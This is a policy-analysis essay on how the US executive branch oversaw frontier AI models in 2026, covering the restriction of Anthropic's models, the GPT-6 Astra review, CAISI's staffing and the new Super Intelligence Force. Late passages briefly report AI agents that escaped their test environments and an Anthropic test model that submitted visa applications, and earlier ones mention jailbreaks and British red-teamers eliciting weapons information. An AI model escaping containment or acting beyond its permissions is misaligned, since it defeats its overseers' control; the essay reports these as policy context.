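Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend, because publishing them would help developers train for them and could give attackers ideas. It is harder to see why the definitions and the steps of the review need to be secret. Semafor reported that industry figures worried companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew nothing about. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome"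 than Biden's policy. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that five Democratic senators asked the White House for its evaluation criteria and for the basis of the restrictions on Anthropic.

The best-documented use of the framework is the review of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and called it a "productive process". He stressed that it was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI rated Astra more dangerous in cybersecurity than any of its previous releases, yet released it 30 days after the August briefing without a visible dispute.

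It is unclear what the review found. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, covers the company's own tests and safeguards but does not mention the government's. There is even less public evidence about how the framework has worked for later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Britain's AI Security Institute published results for that model within weeks of its launch, so a government can evidently release some findings without giving away its tests.

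### Critics who disagree about regulation

Frazier and Rozenshtein, both legal scholars, published their criticism on May 26, after the cancelled signing and before the action against Anthropic. They called the draft order about as modest as a federal measure could be, and concluded that its opponents objected to the government having any settled role. Their main worry was that, without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise when a threat arrived, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Commerce cut off Anthropic's models 17 days after the criticism was published. This seems to bear out their prediction, although Trump had signed the order by then. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a process, so it was of little use on the tenth day.

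Ball, who describes himself as predisposed to sympathize with the administration, found the June action hard even to criticize because there was no text to analyze. Companies also received conflicting signals. The review was voluntary, and Sacks had praised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 broadly, yet Ball concluded in Hyperdimensional that "you do need an explicit green light from the government now". He puts some of the blame on Anthropic, which he thinks should have known to be careful, since it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. This seems a little hard on Anthropic. It could have waited, but the process for getting a green light was not due until August.

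Ball's more lasting argument is about which decisions politicians are suited to make. He thinks they are good at deciding what is fair, such as whether a company may secretly give some users worse answers. But the severity of a jailbreak is a technical question, and the officials who faced it had little time, little technical background and a low opinion of the company involved. He compares this with the Food and Drug Administration, which must explain a refusal in writing and face appeals. He wants Congress to pass a law that constrains the government as well as the industry, but he doesn't want an equivalent agency for AI.

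Bailey, at the market-friendly American Enterprise Institute, called the episode "vibe policymaking". He wrote that, as of mid-July, the government had given no official notice of what triggered its actions or why it lifted them. He added that states step in when federal policy is incoherent, which should bother people who want light regulation. Illinois had just become the first state to require outside audits of AI models.

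The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, focused on who holds power. Trump's order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in the classified tests, yet ten days after the order Commerce took the most drastic step of the year. The center also worried about access to the president. Sacks had delayed the order though he was not on the White House staff, and AI developers, some of whom have donated to Trump or his projects, can make their case to the president directly.

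The Brennan Center wants the government to keep enough leverage to slow or halt a release, while Bailey wants it to see models early without "seizing control of releases". But these critics all complain that nobody could say in advance who would decide or on what evidence. Partisanship probably doesn't explain this shared complaint, since they disagree about how much regulation there should be. But they are all lawyers or policy analysts, who tend to care about procedure, whereas a hospital's head of security might care more about whether somebody fixed the security hole.

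### The case for the administration

A defender of the White House would call June an emergency. A major technology company had reported a way around the safeguards of a model that could break into computer systems. The government had no agreed standard of proof, and waiting for one would have meant leaving the model online for months. Officials acted within days. They let technical staff judge Anthropic's fixes, and the staff rejected the first attempt, which suggests the talks were about more than extracting an apology. The models were back online within three weeks.

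Officials then treated OpenAI more gently, finished the framework on time and reviewed the next major model without public dispute. In July, Altman told an interviewer that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". He predicted that the next review would go more smoothly, and later said that it had. Congress had still passed no law on the subject.

Much of this defense holds up. The government did act quickly, and one that reverses itself in three weeks can at least correct its mistakes. But the public record doesn't show whether the reversal was quick because Anthropic repaired a serious fault or because the fault never justified taking the models offline. The framework did not grow out of the June crisis, since Trump had ordered it on June 2 with the same August deadline. Altman's praise is weak evidence because his company needs the government's goodwill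 for its next launch.

### How the decisions score

Three of the five tests of good oversight apply directly to these decisions: measuring the risk, deciding by a known process, and acting in time.

| Case | Measure the risk | Decide by a known process | Act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Anthropic, June | Partly: agencies ran tests but published no comparison with rival models | No | Partly: within days of the warning, but after release |
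| Request to OpenAI on GPT-5.6, June | Partly: officials saw the model's abilities before launch | No | Yes |
| Review of GPT-6 Astra, by September | Unknown: the threshold and results are secret | Partly: invited companies know the steps | Yes |

The government was better at measuring risk than the phrase "vibe policymaking" suggests. The NSA and CAISI could examine a model and tell its developer that a fix was inadequate. But officials never showed that they could compare one model's risk with another's, and the decision to restrict Anthropic's models while leaving competing models online depended on that comparison.

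The administration reacted quickly, but it was slow to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, its successors went on sale in early June, and the framework was not ready until August. The cancelled signing explains little of this gap, though it gets much of the attention. If Trump had signed on May 21 with the same 60-day deadline, the framework would have been due on July 20, still more than a month after the Anthropic order. The larger delay was the roughly eight weeks between the Mythos announcement and the signing.

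The White House's record is weakest on deciding by a known process. In June, a company could not have known that an investor's warning would reach the Treasury secretary and lead the Commerce Department to impose an export control. Since August, the invited companies have known the steps, but they still face several reviewing officials instead of one and have no known way to appeal. The Super Intelligence Force, created in October, may change who makes the final decision. The Astra review was an easy case because it ended in agreement. No public case has yet shown what happens if the NSA wants another fix on day 30 and the company wants to launch.

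## Does the executive branch have the staff, money and expertise?

If the government and a company disagree about a model on day 30 of a review, the outcome should depend on whose evidence is better. Companies run their own tests, but they have commercial reasons to make their models sound powerful. In Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz argues that the government therefore needs to be able to evaluate the models itself. He also worries about a "talent exodus" from government.

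### What it takes to test a frontier model

Testing requires people who understand both AI and the danger being tested for. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at Britain's AISI trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When ordinary requests failed, they used a custom algorithm. A programmer would probably need a biologist's help to judge whether the chatbot's answer would really help a person make a weapon.

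The results also need a lot of interpretation. A model's performance depends on the software and tools around it, so testers try many setups to find the best it can do. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, they also read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed only because a question was flawed. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overhead.

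Computing power matters because a model may succeed at a hacking task only after many attempts. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarizes AISI research that found that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Some tests also need secure computers and staff with security clearances. If testers need the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the government has to host the model and protect it from theft. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, far fewer than are used to train models. But the facility would have to keep out foreign intelligence services. Such computers are scarce. *Building AI Readiness in the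 U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, reports that a US military command bought 28 advanced chips for classified work in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with that much capacity on classified networks.

Finally, testers need access to the model before its launch, and they need to have built the tests by then. IFP thinks the US government's main testing office needs $84 million a year. This may well be too low, because IFP's cost estimates assume that tests can run "for many years before needing major updates". AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests otherwise, since OpenAI's models beat that test much sooner than expected.

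### CAISI's people and money

That office is the Commerce Department's CAISI, which the America First Policy Institute says has only 20 to 30 full-time employees. The institute lists 21 tasks for CAISI, six from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and 15 from the administration's AI Action Plan, ranging from testing models for biological risks to organizing a hackathon.

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on September 30. Congress provided $10 million. The rest was half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per person, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical staff and nothing else. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put CAISI's yearly allocation at $10 million.

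The administration's 2027 budget proposed raising CAISI's funding to $27 million, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a bare-bones version would cost. But the White House wrote that request before Anthropic announced Mythos. Science adviser Michael Kratsios has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

CAISI cannot demand a model or block a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But it notes that neither companies nor other agencies have to listen to them. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department took it offline in June. In Transformer's view, the results had little influence on that decision,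 though CAISI later helped judge whether Anthropic's fixes were good enough.

CAISI's public record is strongest on foreign models and includes reports on security flaws in the open models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Its work on American models is harder to assess. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found flaws that officials wanted to keep secret, but outsiders can't tell.

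### A missing director and missing reports

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the department's milder account, that Burns was still onboarding when it picked Chris Fall instead.

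The government chose Burns, a specialist, and dropped him within days. He had recently worked for Anthropic, so it was fair to worry about him judging its models, but he could have stayed out of decisions about his former employers. Few people outside the leading labs have worked on frontier models, so a rule against hiring from a lab the White House dislikes would exclude many of the best candidates.

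Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST, its parent agency, was also filling that role.

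CAISI also stopped publishing its assessments in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, ordered the pause while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. The executive order gives CAISI no role, and some officials thought it had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group.

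Officials have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as a recipe for getting around the safeguards of a model already on sale. Those reasons are much weaker for general findings about Chinese models, and these findings help American businesses avoid unsafe products. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made this argument in a June 30 letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. CAISI's pause in publishing was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, but CAISI still wasn't publishing in November, three months after the White House had finished the testing framework.

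By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the center would gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. Being closer to the president's staff might help, since nobody seems to have paid much attention to CAISI's tests in June. But as long as the center's reports stay secret, outsiders can't check whether the White House has changed them.

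### Why the gap with Britain is both six times and ten times

AISI, the British counterpart, is much larger. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, says AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models. DSIT budgeted £66 million (about $88 million) for it in 2025–26 and plans £60 million (about $80 million) a year after that until 2029–30.

Estimates of the funding gap vary because they compare different amounts. Transformer and the Associated Press don't give the British figures behind their ratios, but the ratios closely match the official budgets.

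| Source | US money | UK money | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $15 million, including the loan | Probably the 2025–26 budget, about $88 million | Almost 6 times |
| ABC News (Associated Press) | $10 million a year, without the loan | Probably the 2026–27 budget, about $80 million | About 8 times |
| Federation of American Scientists | $10 million a year | £100 million in initial funding, about $125 million | Roughly 10 times |
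| America First Policy Institute | $30 million in total since CAISI's founding | Over $330 million in total commitments | Over 10 times |

Six times is the fairest figure for fiscal 2026. Now that the loan period has ended, eight times is closer, unless Congress or the Commerce Department has found more money. The two larger figures include start-up money or several years' commitments. None of the four figures is adjusted for the size of the two governments. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of its total budget.

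AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. Its advantages are more money, a budget that is roughly known until 2030, and leaders with better access to the rest of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It has hired from OpenAI and Google, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. A multi-year budget is especially useful for hiring, because researchers who leave a lab want to know that their new job will exist in two years.

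But Britain's AISI depends on companies agreeing to share their models. If an American lab refused, the British government would have less leverage than the US government, which can use export controls and federal contracts.

### The security agencies, the Treasury and BIS

Executive Order 14409 directed the NSA, the Treasury and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) to test AI models' hacking abilities. Of the three, CISA has lost the most. By June 2026, the administration had shrunk CISA's workforce by a third and pushed out almost every senior career official, according to the Brennan Center. The agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. Officials say the cuts return CISA to its core mission after it strayed into policing misinformation.

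That defense might justify closing particular programs, but not losing almost the whole senior career staff. Protecting hospitals, banks and utilities from AI-assisted attacks is central to CISA's mission. Even after the cuts, CISA has far more employees than CAISI, so it probably lacks experienced managers and AI specialists more than it lacks people in general. It also lacked access to the relevant technology at a critical time. IFP notes that CISA still couldn't use Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it.

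The NSA is much better equipped. It has the hackers, cleared staff and classified computers to decide which models count as covered frontier models. It avoided steep budget cuts, though the Brennan Center says a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025 could make the work harder to coordinate. Its main limitation is subject-matter expertise. A code-breaking agency isn't the obvious place to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and IFP expects such tests to need partners like the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

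The Treasury helps set up the tests and runs the clearinghouse for fixing software flaws. It knows banks' security problems well, but the Brennan Center doubts that it has the expertise to lead the government's whole response to AI risks. Running the clearinghouse is a more realistic job for it, because much of the work is getting companies to share information and repair their software, and the Treasury already has close contacts with the banks.

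The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline, although it had no testing role under the order. It specializes in deciding which goods and technology may be exported and under what license. It could therefore act against a model, but it needed the NSA and CAISI to tell it when the problem was over.

### Pay limits and the US Tech Force

The government has a hard time competing for AI researchers. Under the 2025 pay scales that the America First Policy Institute cites, most federal employees could earn no more than $195,200 in salary, or $250,600 with bonuses. The institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. New officials may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, and people leaving OpenAI or Anthropic could lose more from this than from the lower salary.

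Slow hiring is an easier problem to fix. Agencies can already skip much of the usual hiring process for technical AI jobs until 2028. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can also approve "critical position pay" above the normal limit, so the administration could raise some salaries without waiting for Congress.

The administration's largest hiring effort is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced in December 2025. Each cohort is supposed to place 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. Most large agencies would get teams of about 30 to 40, and managers would come from the private sector. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. In a June 2026 order, Trump told OPM to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the program by August 1.

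The response suggests that many technologists would work for the government if applying were easy, and even one team of 30 would roughly double CAISI's staff. But most fellows will build or buy software for agencies, and someone who can modernize a benefits website may not be able to find a new way around a model's safeguards. The short terms are also poorly suited to long-term oversight. A fellow who starts in January 2027 will leave by January 2029, just as a new administration arrives and most needs people who remember earlier tests.

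### Do political appointees run agencies worse?

Critics often assume that an agency under political control will perform badly. The political scientist David Lewis examined this assumption in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), named after the 1883 law that began replacing political patronage with hiring by merit. He compared bureaus run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants, using the scores of several hundred federal programs and adjusting for differences between the programs. The George W. Bush administration had scored the programs from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results.

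The appointees' programs scored about five or six points lower than those run by career managers. Appointees tended to have more education and more varied careers, but neither was linked to better scores. Career managers had more experience in the bureau they ran and stayed longer, and both were linked to better scores. Bush's own budget office did the scoring, so bias against his appointees is an unlikely explanation. A later study by Nick Gallo and Lewis, *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (2012), found that appointees from the campaign or the party did worse than other appointees.

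These studies can't fully separate the manager's effect from the job's. A president might, for example, send appointees to programs that were already in trouble. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) avoided this problem in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, a study of Brazilian towns. They compared towns where the mayor's party barely lost an election with towns where it barely won, which should otherwise be similar. When a new party took over, it replaced more school staff, and test scores in the schools it controlled were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. The drop is small. Local schools outside the mayor's control showed no such effect, so the turnover is a plausible cause.

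None of this research involved AI, and it is weak evidence on whether a political appointee would misjudge a dangerous model. It measures how well people run fairly settled programs, where years of experience in the bureau are valuable. In a field this new, someone from a lab may know more than any career official. AISI relies heavily on such outsiders and has a strong record. Another study, by Lewis, George Krause and James Douglas in 2006, found that US states forecast their revenue more accurately when either the leaders or the staff of the forecasting agency, but not both, were politically selected and the others were chosen on merit. An appointed director with expert career staff could therefore work well at CAISI.

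The findings on experience and turnover are more relevant. CAISI went from Burns to Fall to an acting director in about three months, so no director had time to gain the experience that Lewis linked to better management. The available evidence suggests that the staff kept the testing going, but they would find it harder to win an argument with the Treasury or the White House without a leader who had been there for a while.

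### Could others make up for a small CAISI?

The shortage of money began before Trump returned to office. NIST's offices were reportedly "crumbling", and CAISI's predecessor under Biden also had a tiny budget. Congress has never given the center a permanent legal basis. A president's governing style therefore explains only part of the problem. But the current administration could have moved money to CAISI without a new law. IFP says NIST has an account of about $1.1 billion for research and services, of which roughly 70% is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part. Other NIST laboratories, some of which do important work, would lose that money. Money was not the reason for the decisions to drop Burns and stop publication.

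A small unit with good people can also do a lot. CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes in June, and Budd's letter says that the leading labs trust CAISI's experts. Still, 20 to 30 people have to cover hacking, biology, foreign models and technical standards, and several companies may want reviews in the same month. A team that small can give excellent advice on one urgent case, but it will struggle to retest older models while also replacing its outdated tests.

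Intelligence agencies could take over some of this work. They have money, clearances and secure computers, and their director, Jay Clayton, already leads the SI Force, as DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). But the America First Policy Institute says they have been sending more requests to CAISI, which suggests they lack some of its expertise. Intelligence agencies also publish much less than a standards agency normally does. An agency that breaks into foreign computers can use a model that is good at hacking itself, so it may not always want the same restrictions as an agency that protects hospitals.

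Outside auditors can pay market salaries, which would solve a problem Congress has not addressed for years. Under the Accord, six companies agreed to hire such auditors by the end of 2026. The companies will presumably choose and pay them, as they do with financial auditors, so the government will need staff who can tell a thorough audit from a lenient one. As of November, the administration hadn't said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

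## Who coordinates the agencies, and how are their disputes settled?

Good testers help only if their findings reach an official who can act on them. No single agency could have handled the June dispute over Anthropic's models alone. Amazon took its warning to the Treasury secretary, but the NSA and CAISI had the technical knowledge, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had the legal power to restrict the models.

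The administration's orders spread the work just as widely. Under the White House's June 2 order, the budget office works with the national cyber director and the head of CISA to look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days later, is addressed to 15 officials, from the secretary of state to the director of the FBI. The commerce secretary is not among them, although his department runs both CAISI and export controls.

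### Shared powers and how agencies manage them

The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi examined this kind of problem in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). Congress often gives several agencies overlapping or closely related powers. The agencies may then duplicate work, contradict one another, or each assume that another is handling a problem. Freeman and Rossi don't think that merging agencies is usually the answer. Agencies with different expertise can catch each other's mistakes, and a merger may simply move the disagreement inside a larger department. They discuss four main tools for coordinating agencies instead:

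- Consultation, in which one agency asks another for its view before acting. The agency that decides can often ignore the advice.
- Agreements between agencies, which divide up work or information. Officials can write them quickly, but courts rarely enforce them.
- Joint policymaking, as when the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Department wrote matching standards for car emissions and fuel economy.
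- Management by the president, through the budget office, a White House adviser or a task force.

AI oversight in 2026 has relied mostly on consultation and presidential management. An agreement between agencies might have helped in June. For example, Commerce could have promised to get a written assessment from the NSA and CAISI within two days of any warning and before restricting a model. Such an agreement would have needed no new law, though the president could still have overruled it.

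Presidential management looks like the strongest tool because the president can give orders to every department involved. But it works badly if his advisers disagree and he has no reliable way to hear their arguments.

### Three ways to run a White House

In *Managing the White House* (1974), Richard Tanner Johnson compared presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon and described three management styles. The political scientist Alexander George later developed the comparison.

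Dwight Eisenhower used a formal style, in which advisers have fixed responsibilities and staff turn their work into options for the president. This saves the president time, but staff can filter out unwelcome opinions, and the process can be slow in a crisis. Franklin Roosevelt's style was competitive. He gave people overlapping assignments and let them fight. He heard plenty of ideas this way, but it wore out his staff, and he had to settle every dispute himself. John F. Kennedy's style was collegial, most famously during the Cuban missile crisis, when a small group of advisers worked on the whole problem as a team. Such a group needs a lot of the president's attention, and its members can start to agree too easily.

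George proposed a system called "multiple advocacy" to keep the open disagreement of Roosevelt's White House without its disorder. Advisers argue for rival options in front of the president before he decides, and a neutral manager keeps the contest fair. The manager finds staff or information for any side that lacks them, and brings in an advocate for any serious option that nobody is defending.

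In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), George set three conditions for multiple advocacy: the sides need roughly comparable influence, expertise, information and skill in argument; the president has to take part and enforce the rules; and there has to be enough time for real debate. George warned that a manager who is also an advocate, a public spokesman or the head of an operation will find it hard to stay neutral. He also accepted that an advisory system has to suit the president's temperament, since a president can ignore any system he dislikes.

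### Biden's AI Council

The Biden administration's arrangements were mostly formal. Executive Order 14110 gave dozens of tasks to named agencies, usually with deadlines, and created a White House AI Council under Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy. An October 2024 national security memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the main contact for companies on voluntary testing. The next month the institute set up a joint testing group with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, among others.

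A company therefore knew which office to call, and the office that tested a model had a regular way to reach the specialists. But Reed had also led much of the White House's work on AI policy, so he was hardly a neutral manager. The system never faced a case like Mythos, so nobody knows how well it would have handled a dispute in which Commerce wanted to withdraw a model and the Treasury didn't.

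Both administrations have also used the Chief AI Officers Council, which brings together the officials responsible for AI inside each agency. It mainly coordinates the government's own use of AI, so it could not have settled the argument over Mythos. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) compares the council's 17 members under Biden with its nine under Trump. It finds that Biden's council emphasized common safeguards and reviews across agencies, while Trump's puts more weight on deploying AI quickly. Trump's version may help capable agencies move faster, but weaker ones could fall behind. In June 2026, 17 months into Trump's term, his council was still getting organized.

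Denford and colleagues classified Biden's council members by the job they held before joining and Trump's by their current job. They report that 89% of Trump's members came from a previous job in government, compared with 19% of Biden's. Much of that gap may come from this difference in method, because members of a federal council will mostly have current jobs in government.

### Sacks as adviser and advocate

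David Sacks was the main White House official on AI from January 2025 to March 2026. The January 2025 order, in CustomsMobile's copy, requires the science adviser, the national security adviser and the special adviser for AI and crypto, which was Sacks's post, to jointly review the policies made under Biden's order. Sacks nonetheless had unusual influence. The Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) describes him as Silicon Valley's primary advocate inside the White House and a key architect of its AI policy.

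This made Sacks a poor fit for the role of George's neutral manager. He was also a part-time official, a "special government employee" who could keep working in the private sector but could serve the government for no more than 130 days. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) notes that he did not serve those days consecutively.

Having one dominant adviser gave the administration a consistent message, and its early orders all aimed to remove obstacles for AI companies. But agencies' decisions were less consistent. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* (spring 2026), the economist Scott Wallsten pointed out that separate officials had handled chip exports, the safety institute and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic without a common framework. He called the result "a collection of unrelated decisions".

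Wallsten went too far when he took the safety institute's renaming as a judgment that testing models before release was not the government's job. By May, the renamed institute, CAISI, had early-access agreements with three more companies. His broader complaint has held up better, because the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June had little to do with the testing process that Trump had ordered ten days earlier.

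### Bessent, Wiles and the rival camps

Sacks left just before Anthropic announced Mythos, and nobody took over his role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became an informal leader on AI because he was worried about the banks. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), chief of staff Susie Wiles did not usually handle AI day to day, but she took Bessent's concerns seriously and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. One source considered Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had openly disdained the company.

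By October there were two camps, according to Curi. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks, now an outside adviser, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies.

The two camps aren't clearly divided, even within the National Economic Council. Axios' sources saw the council's Ryan Baasch as the person carrying on Sacks's work inside the White House, but its head, Kevin Hassett, had compared new models to drugs that need proof of safety. Hegseth doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because cutting a company off from federal contracts isn't a hands-off policy, but it doesn't help anyone test a model.

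A defender of the administration could say that this rivalry was useful. If Sacks had still controlled what reached the president, Bessent's warning might have had no effect. Instead, the White House moved from a mostly hands-off policy to a testing order in about two months. The Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported in September that senior officials had also met almost daily in recent months to discuss possible guardrails, so not everything was settled by phone. These meetings seem closer to Kennedy's style than to Roosevelt's.

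The problem is that Sacks stopped the May signing with a private call, the kind of move George's system exists largely to prevent. Wiles might have been the natural person to insist on a joint meeting, but she had already taken a side. The camps were still at odds in September, when the administration was urging other countries to follow its lead on AI, as Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*.

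### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the SI Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Michael, personnel director Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance, Hegseth and Bessent as members. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice advise the group from outside government. It reports to Trump and Wiles, and Stan notes that it has no budget.

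Both camps are therefore represented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is not on Riley's list, though Curi reports that his department manages the reviews, which by October had covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The SI Force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting. This started a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. Under the charter, the group plans responses to AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Bessent could cite the goal of responding to threats, and Sacks the goal of preventing overregulation and capture, but this wording doesn't establish which takes priority when they conflict.

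The leaders have divided up some of the work. Stan reports that Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the Accord, while Michael is building a system for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Kupor is consulting industries such as energy and finance.

Nothing the group had produced by early December was binding. In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, it warned companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports. On December 3 it agreed on dates with the companies that had signed the Accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that both sides repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first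 meeting. Clayton has promised a report within the 120 days recommending how agencies can better use their existing powers.

The group also commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: the protection of computer systems and essential services, biological risks and other uses of AI that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and "model control and accountability". The subjects are sensible, but the choice of advisers is awkward. The American Institute of Physics reported in March that Sacks would co-chair the council with science adviser Michael Kratsios. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) named the heads of Meta and Nvidia among its members, and both companies have signed the Accord.

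People who build AI know a lot about its risks, so their advice is useful. But the best-known figure in one camp would help supply the evidence for a dispute in which he has taken a side. The SI Force could correct for this by asking CAISI and the NSA for a separate assessment and giving both to the president.

Clayton has some of the qualities George wanted in a manager. His regular job is to get rival intelligence agencies to work together, and he was not a leading figure in either camp. But he is also a public spokesman and has taken a position on at least one major question. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown to allow more time for evaluation, Clayton said on television that no American should consider it a good strategy.

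| Arrangement | Neutral manager? | Evenly matched sides? | President hears rivals together? | Time for debate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI Council | Doubtful: Reed also shaped policy | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, but no emergency tested it |
| Sacks as adviser | No | Probably not | Little sign of it | Yes |
| Bessent and Wiles | No | Roughly | Not before the May cancellation | Weeks in May, days in June |
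| SI Force | Partly | Partly: both camps have members, but Commerce apparently doesn't | No public evidence yet | Yes for its report, unknown for an emergency |

### One roof, or the same dispute in one room?

According to Curi, the SI Force brings together the administration's scattered AI projects, but the camps will probably fight over any rules it proposes.

There is considerable support for the favorable reading. For the first time since March, one named official has the job of coordinating AI policy, with direct access to the president. Companies have been told to report incidents, and a particular official is responsible for building the reporting system. Kupor plays down the divisions and says there is "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. That may be true, but the camps disagree about whether oversight helps the United States win or holds it back,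 so sharing that goal does little to settle their disputes.

On the less favorable reading, the SI Force is a temporary committee that keeps the camps talking without making either give way. Its decisions so far fit this reading, because with voluntary deadlines Bessent gets some oversight and Sacks avoids a new regulation. They also fit the favorable reading, since any new body would sensibly start with what its members can agree on.

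Incident reporting already offers a better test of whether the SI Force can settle disputes. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that researches AI risks, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Michael wants labs to report such incidents promptly, but a company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible if the FTC can use the report against it. If the SI Force published a rule on what the FTC may do with these reports, that would be good evidence that it can settle disputes, because one of its own vice chairs would probably have to give something up.

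The next disagreement over a model, for example if the NSA wants another fix and the company wants to launch, would also show how well the SI Force coordinates the agencies. If it hears both the technical staff and the officials who favor release, gives Trump both arguments and explains the decision to the company, it is doing what George had in mind. If Commerce acts without telling the others, or an adviser reverses the decision in a private call, little has changed since May.

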